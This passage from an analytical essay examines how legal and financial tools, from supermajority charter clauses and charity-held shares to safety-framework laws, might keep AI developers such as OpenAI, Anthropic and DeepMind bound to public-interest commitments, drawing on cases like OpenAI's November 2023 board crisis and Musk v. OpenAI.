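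A charter can require a large majority, say 80% of the votes, for any change to the public's rights. Delaware law then requires the same 80% to remove that rule, so a smaller majority can't lower the threshold first. But a merger may get around it. In the 1990s, Avatex planned to merge into an empty subsidiary, Xetava. The merger would have replaced Avatex's preferred shares, and their special rights, with ordinary shares. Delaware's Supreme Court ruled in 1998 that the preferred shareholders could vote on the plan, because their terms covered changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". Shareholders in an earlier case got no vote because their terms lacked those words. A protective clause should therefore mention mergers, break-ups, sales of technology and moves to another state.

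A designer can also give one share a veto over certain decisions, but the veto protects the public only while its holder is willing to use it. Reuters, the news agency, created such a share to protect its independence when it joined the stock market in 1984. The company's rules were meant to keep any shareholder below 15%, but in 2008 the trustees who held the share let the Thomson family's company take about 53% in a merger. The British government gave up a similar veto over the carmaker Jaguar in 1989, more than a year before it was due to expire, and Ford bought the company. Both holders may have made the right decision.

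Giving shares to a charity in advance is harder to undo than promising them, because the charity keeps the shares unless someone takes them away, while a promise gives the public nothing until someone carries it out. Dilution can still shrink the charity's stake. A 5% stake would fall to about 3% if new investors got 10% of the enlarged company every year for five years. A transfer also offers much less protection if the company picks the recipient's directors or owns the recipient, as Anthropic owns its Public Benefit Fund.

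Someone outside the company also needs the right to sue. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, notes that typically only the state attorney general and a nonprofit's own directors can enforce the directors' duties. A contract can give that right to others, such as a charity due to receive the money. The company may then try to settle for a small sum or wait out the deadline for suing. Delaware normally allows three years for contract claims, but a written contract involving at least $100,000 can extend this to up to 20 years, and a long-term pledge should do so.

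A statute is harder to remove than a contract, but it may not require much. California's SB 53 makes large AI developers publish safety frameworks, their policies for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers face a fine of up to $1 million each time they violate their own framework. OpenAI takes in that much in less than 15 minutes. Developers also write the frameworks themselves, so the law gives them a reason to promise less.

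Terms that bind every competitor remove the argument that a company would put itself at a disadvantage by acting responsibly alone. They also give all the companies the same reason to lobby for repeal, and a foreign rival not bound by the terms gives them a good argument for it. Some developers instead make their own safeguards depend on what competitors do. Stelling and colleagues point out that this can start a downward spiral, because one company that lowers its standards also lowers the baseline for the others. A safer rule would let a competitor's behaviour raise a company's obligations but never reduce them.

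### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board controlled the company, answered to no shareholders and had no duty to make a profit. Altman returned five days later after employees protested, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

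Employees had a lot of money at stake. They were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023). Thrive Capital, the investment firm leading the purchase, had not yet sent the money and told the board that Altman's departure would affect its decision, BNN Bloomberg reported.

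Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Nearly all of OpenAI's more than 700 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated the two men, according to Fortune (2023). Microsoft offered jobs to all of them, Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported from the Musk trial. This made the threat credible because staff could quit without risking unemployment. The directors could have kept legal control of OpenAI, but they might have had hardly anyone left to run it.

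Nover reported in *OpenAI moves forward with stock sale* that the share sale was set to go ahead after Altman's return. The sale closed in February 2024 and valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Shares worth $1 million at the earlier valuation were worth about $2.8 million at the new one.

This does not prove that employees put money before the mission. Many trusted Altman, and the board gave them almost no evidence against him. It had no detailed public case ready, even though Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and one of the directors who dismissed Altman, told the court in 2026 that he had been considering his concerns for about a year. Within days, Sutskever also signed the employees' letter. Still, the share sale and the wish to keep Altman both pushed staff in the same direction, and the board had nothing comparable to offer them.

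A board that may need to dismiss a chief executive should prepare for this kind of pressure. It needs reasons it can publish the same day, a successor whom staff will accept, and a supplier of computing power that can't cut the company off in retaliation. Any share sale for employees should go ahead regardless of who runs the company.

### DeepMind's bid for independence

After Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2014, DeepMind's founders spent years asking for an independent legal structure. In 2021 Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal that they had considered a form used by nonprofits, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind told its staff in April of that year.

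Google owned DeepMind outright, so it could refuse to give DeepMind an independent structure. DeepMind also depended on Google's money. It lost £477 million in 2019, and Google's parent waived a £1.1 billion debt that year. DeepMind's researchers could have threatened to leave, as OpenAI's later did, but they would have needed someone else to fund their very expensive research. The founders had more leverage before the sale, when Google still needed their agreement. Anyone who wants a developer to have an independent structure should get it in writing before the investor's money arrives.

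### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, when it was purely a nonprofit, and later sued, accusing its leaders of turning it into a moneymaking business. A victory might have encouraged other donors to enforce a charity's founding mission in court, but on 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict that day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

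The time limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment (The Free Press Journal). The jury answered only questions about timing (The Decoder, 2026), so it did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk said he would appeal, and a week later his lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase on his antitrust claims (Swift, 2026, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*).

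As of late November, there was no sign of a decision on appeal. *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), published on 26 November by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, described the May defeat without mentioning an appeal ruling. It reported that two of Musk's companies will face OpenAI before a Texas jury in March 2027, but that case concerns an alleged chatbot monopoly, not OpenAI's mission.

Time limits on lawsuits are a particular problem when an organisation changes gradually. OpenAI moved away from its original nonprofit form in several steps between 2019 and 2025. Few people would pay to sue over the first step, and by the time the whole change is visible, it may be too late to challenge the early steps. The contract should therefore require the company to certify every year that it has kept its promises, and let the recipient sue if a certificate is false.

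Judges may also hesitate to undo a deal after people have invested under it. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* points out that reversing OpenAI's restructuring would have created immediate uncertainty about its governance and ability to raise money. The attorneys general of California and Delaware avoided this problem by negotiating their concessions before the deal closed. A right to approve changes beforehand therefore protects the public's claim better than a right to sue afterwards.

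### How well companies keep voluntary commitments

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on AI safety, security and public trust. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke these into 30 yes-or-no tests and looked for public evidence that companies had met them by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

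Companies did best on the promises that burdened them least. Every company had reported what its models could do, which also helps to sell them. Many got full marks for labelling AI-made images and sound because they had no models that made either. Eleven scored zero on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, from theft. But a company may keep its security measures secret for good reason, so a zero doesn't prove that it had none. A high score also doesn't prove that the commitment changed anything, since the company might have done the same without it.

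At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 20 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight had not yet done so. Stelling and colleagues graded 12 published frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The grades measure how much companies promised, not whether they kept their promises. But vague promises are easy to keep, and many frameworks said only that the company "may consider" serious steps such as a pause.

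Some promises also weakened over time. In February 2025 xAI committed in its framework to notify law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies, but by August the framework said only that xAI "may" do so. Google DeepMind removed a numerical definition of dangerously fast AI research and began allowing small increases in risk relative to competitors. Stelling and colleagues caution that the companies' practices may not have changed, but neither company clearly explained its revisions.

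Anthropic did explain a much larger change, which it made in February 2026. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment and now publishes plans for its own safeguards, along with recommendations for the whole industry.

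Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons: tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. For example, no company could yet protect its models from the most capable government hackers without help from national security agencies. Semafor reported that an executive also told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

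These are serious reasons, and in Gan's model of an AI race one developer's restraint achieved only about a quarter of what a common rule would. Anthropic had also kept an expensive part of its policy. In May 2025 it introduced stronger protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, at what it called a reasonable cost. But before the most demanding levels could test its promise to pause, Anthropic ended that promise, as time inconsistency would predict. Its rivals' behaviour and the lack of federal regulation were also foreseeable in 2023, so a better policy would have stated in advance what Anthropic would do if no other developer followed.

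### Does every mission drift?

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for companies' tendency to abandon their social commitments under pressure from the stock market. Suppose a company's shares trade at $100 and a bidder offers $110, planning to save money by dumping waste that will do $30 of damage per share. A small shareholder may hate pollution, but her decision almost certainly won't affect whether the bid succeeds, so she takes the extra $10. If the others reason the same way, the bidder wins. Managers who want to keep their jobs may start dumping waste before anyone bids, so that nobody can profit by buying the company to do the same.

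*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic designed their structures to limit the power of ordinary shareholders, but that the greater threat comes from employees and suppliers whom the companies paid in equity. These "superstakeholders" want profit as much as other investors do, and they can also ruin a company by withholding their work or computing power. The chapter suggests that a public benefit corporation's legal duties probably would not have saved OpenAI's board in 2023.

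The November crisis fits this argument closely, but the chapter grew partly out of that crisis, so the crisis can't count as an independent test. The other cases fit less well. Microsoft was both an investor and a supplier when OpenAI removed its caps, but SoftBank, which made as much as $20 billion conditional on new profit rules, was mainly an investor. DeepMind's attempt failed because its only shareholder refused. Anthropic blamed rivals and weak regulation for its policy change, and there is no direct evidence that employees' shares affected the decision. The chapter is therefore right to add staff and suppliers to the list of threats, but it shouldn't treat the threat from ordinary owners as negligible.

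Drift also isn't inevitable. Danish foundations have controlled large companies for generations, though most of those companies were profitable and didn't need tens of billions of dollars from new investors every year.

One remedy in the chapter would make breaking a promise more expensive as the company grows. A socially minded lender would accept low interest, but its loan would turn into shares if the company abandoned its mission. Suppose the company promises to give away 10%, and the loan converts into 15% of the company if that promise is broken. Breaking it would save the owners 10% and cost them 15%, whether the company was worth $100 billion or $2 trillion. In the formula above, *K* would grow with *V*, so growth alone would never make breaking the promise worthwhile.

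The lender should be a charity that will use the shares for the same purpose, since an ordinary investor would gain from a breach and might encourage one. Someone else should decide whether a breach has occurred. According to the chapter, the main difficulty is finding enough lenders willing to accept a low return. A company could get the same protection without a loan by giving a charity a warrant that takes effect only if the company breaks its promise.

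### Which tools would last?

The last two columns of this table are judgements, based on a few cases, of whether each tool would survive a tenfold rise in the developer's value and how much confidence the evidence supports.

| Tool | Who gains if it ends | Who can end it, and how fast | Who can stop them | Judgement: would it last? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay tied to public measures | Executives and staff facing a pay cut | The board, at the next pay review | Usually nobody outside the company | Probably in name only, because the board can set easy targets | Medium |
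| Cash pay for risk evaluators | Managers who want fewer warnings | Management, within weeks | Nobody, unless a regulator requires it | Perhaps, because ending it would save little money | Low |
| Profit cap in one company's contracts | Investors near the limit | The company and its investors, within months | State officials, if a charity is owed the excess | No, because the reward for removing it is largest when it starts to matter | High |
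| Profit cap set by law for all developers | All developers and their investors | The legislature, usually over years | Voters | Probably, if owners can still earn more in ways that help the public | Low |
| Windfall clause | Shareholders, once a windfall looks likely | The company and the recipient by agreement, or the company alone through a loophole, within months | The recipient, if it is independent and can afford to sue | Probably not without a strong recipient; no leading developer has publicly signed one | Low |
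| Founders' non-binding pledges | The founders and their heirs | Each founder alone, at once | Nobody | Only if the founder stays willing, until the shares have moved | High |
| Public benefit corporation status | Shareholders who want fewer duties on directors | The board and a majority of votes, within months | Whoever controls the board or enough votes | Probably, because keeping it costs owners little | Medium |
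| Shares owned by an independent charity | The company's other owners | The charity's directors, by agreeing to a bad exchange, over months | State officials and courts | Yes, though its percentage will shrink; a fund the developer still owns is much weaker | Medium |
| Votes held by a public-benefit body | Investors, executives and staff with shares | Whoever meets the amendment threshold, within months; key staff can force a retreat within days | The body, and state officials if it is a charity | On paper, yes; in a crisis it may give way | Medium |
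| Public wealth fund | Developers, and politicians who want cash | The legislature, over a year or more; managers can sell shares sooner | Courts and voters | The fund probably would, but its independence from ministers might not | Medium |
| Citizens' dividend | Politicians who need money for other things | The legislature, in one budget | Voters | Probably, but at a lower amount than the formula promises | Medium |
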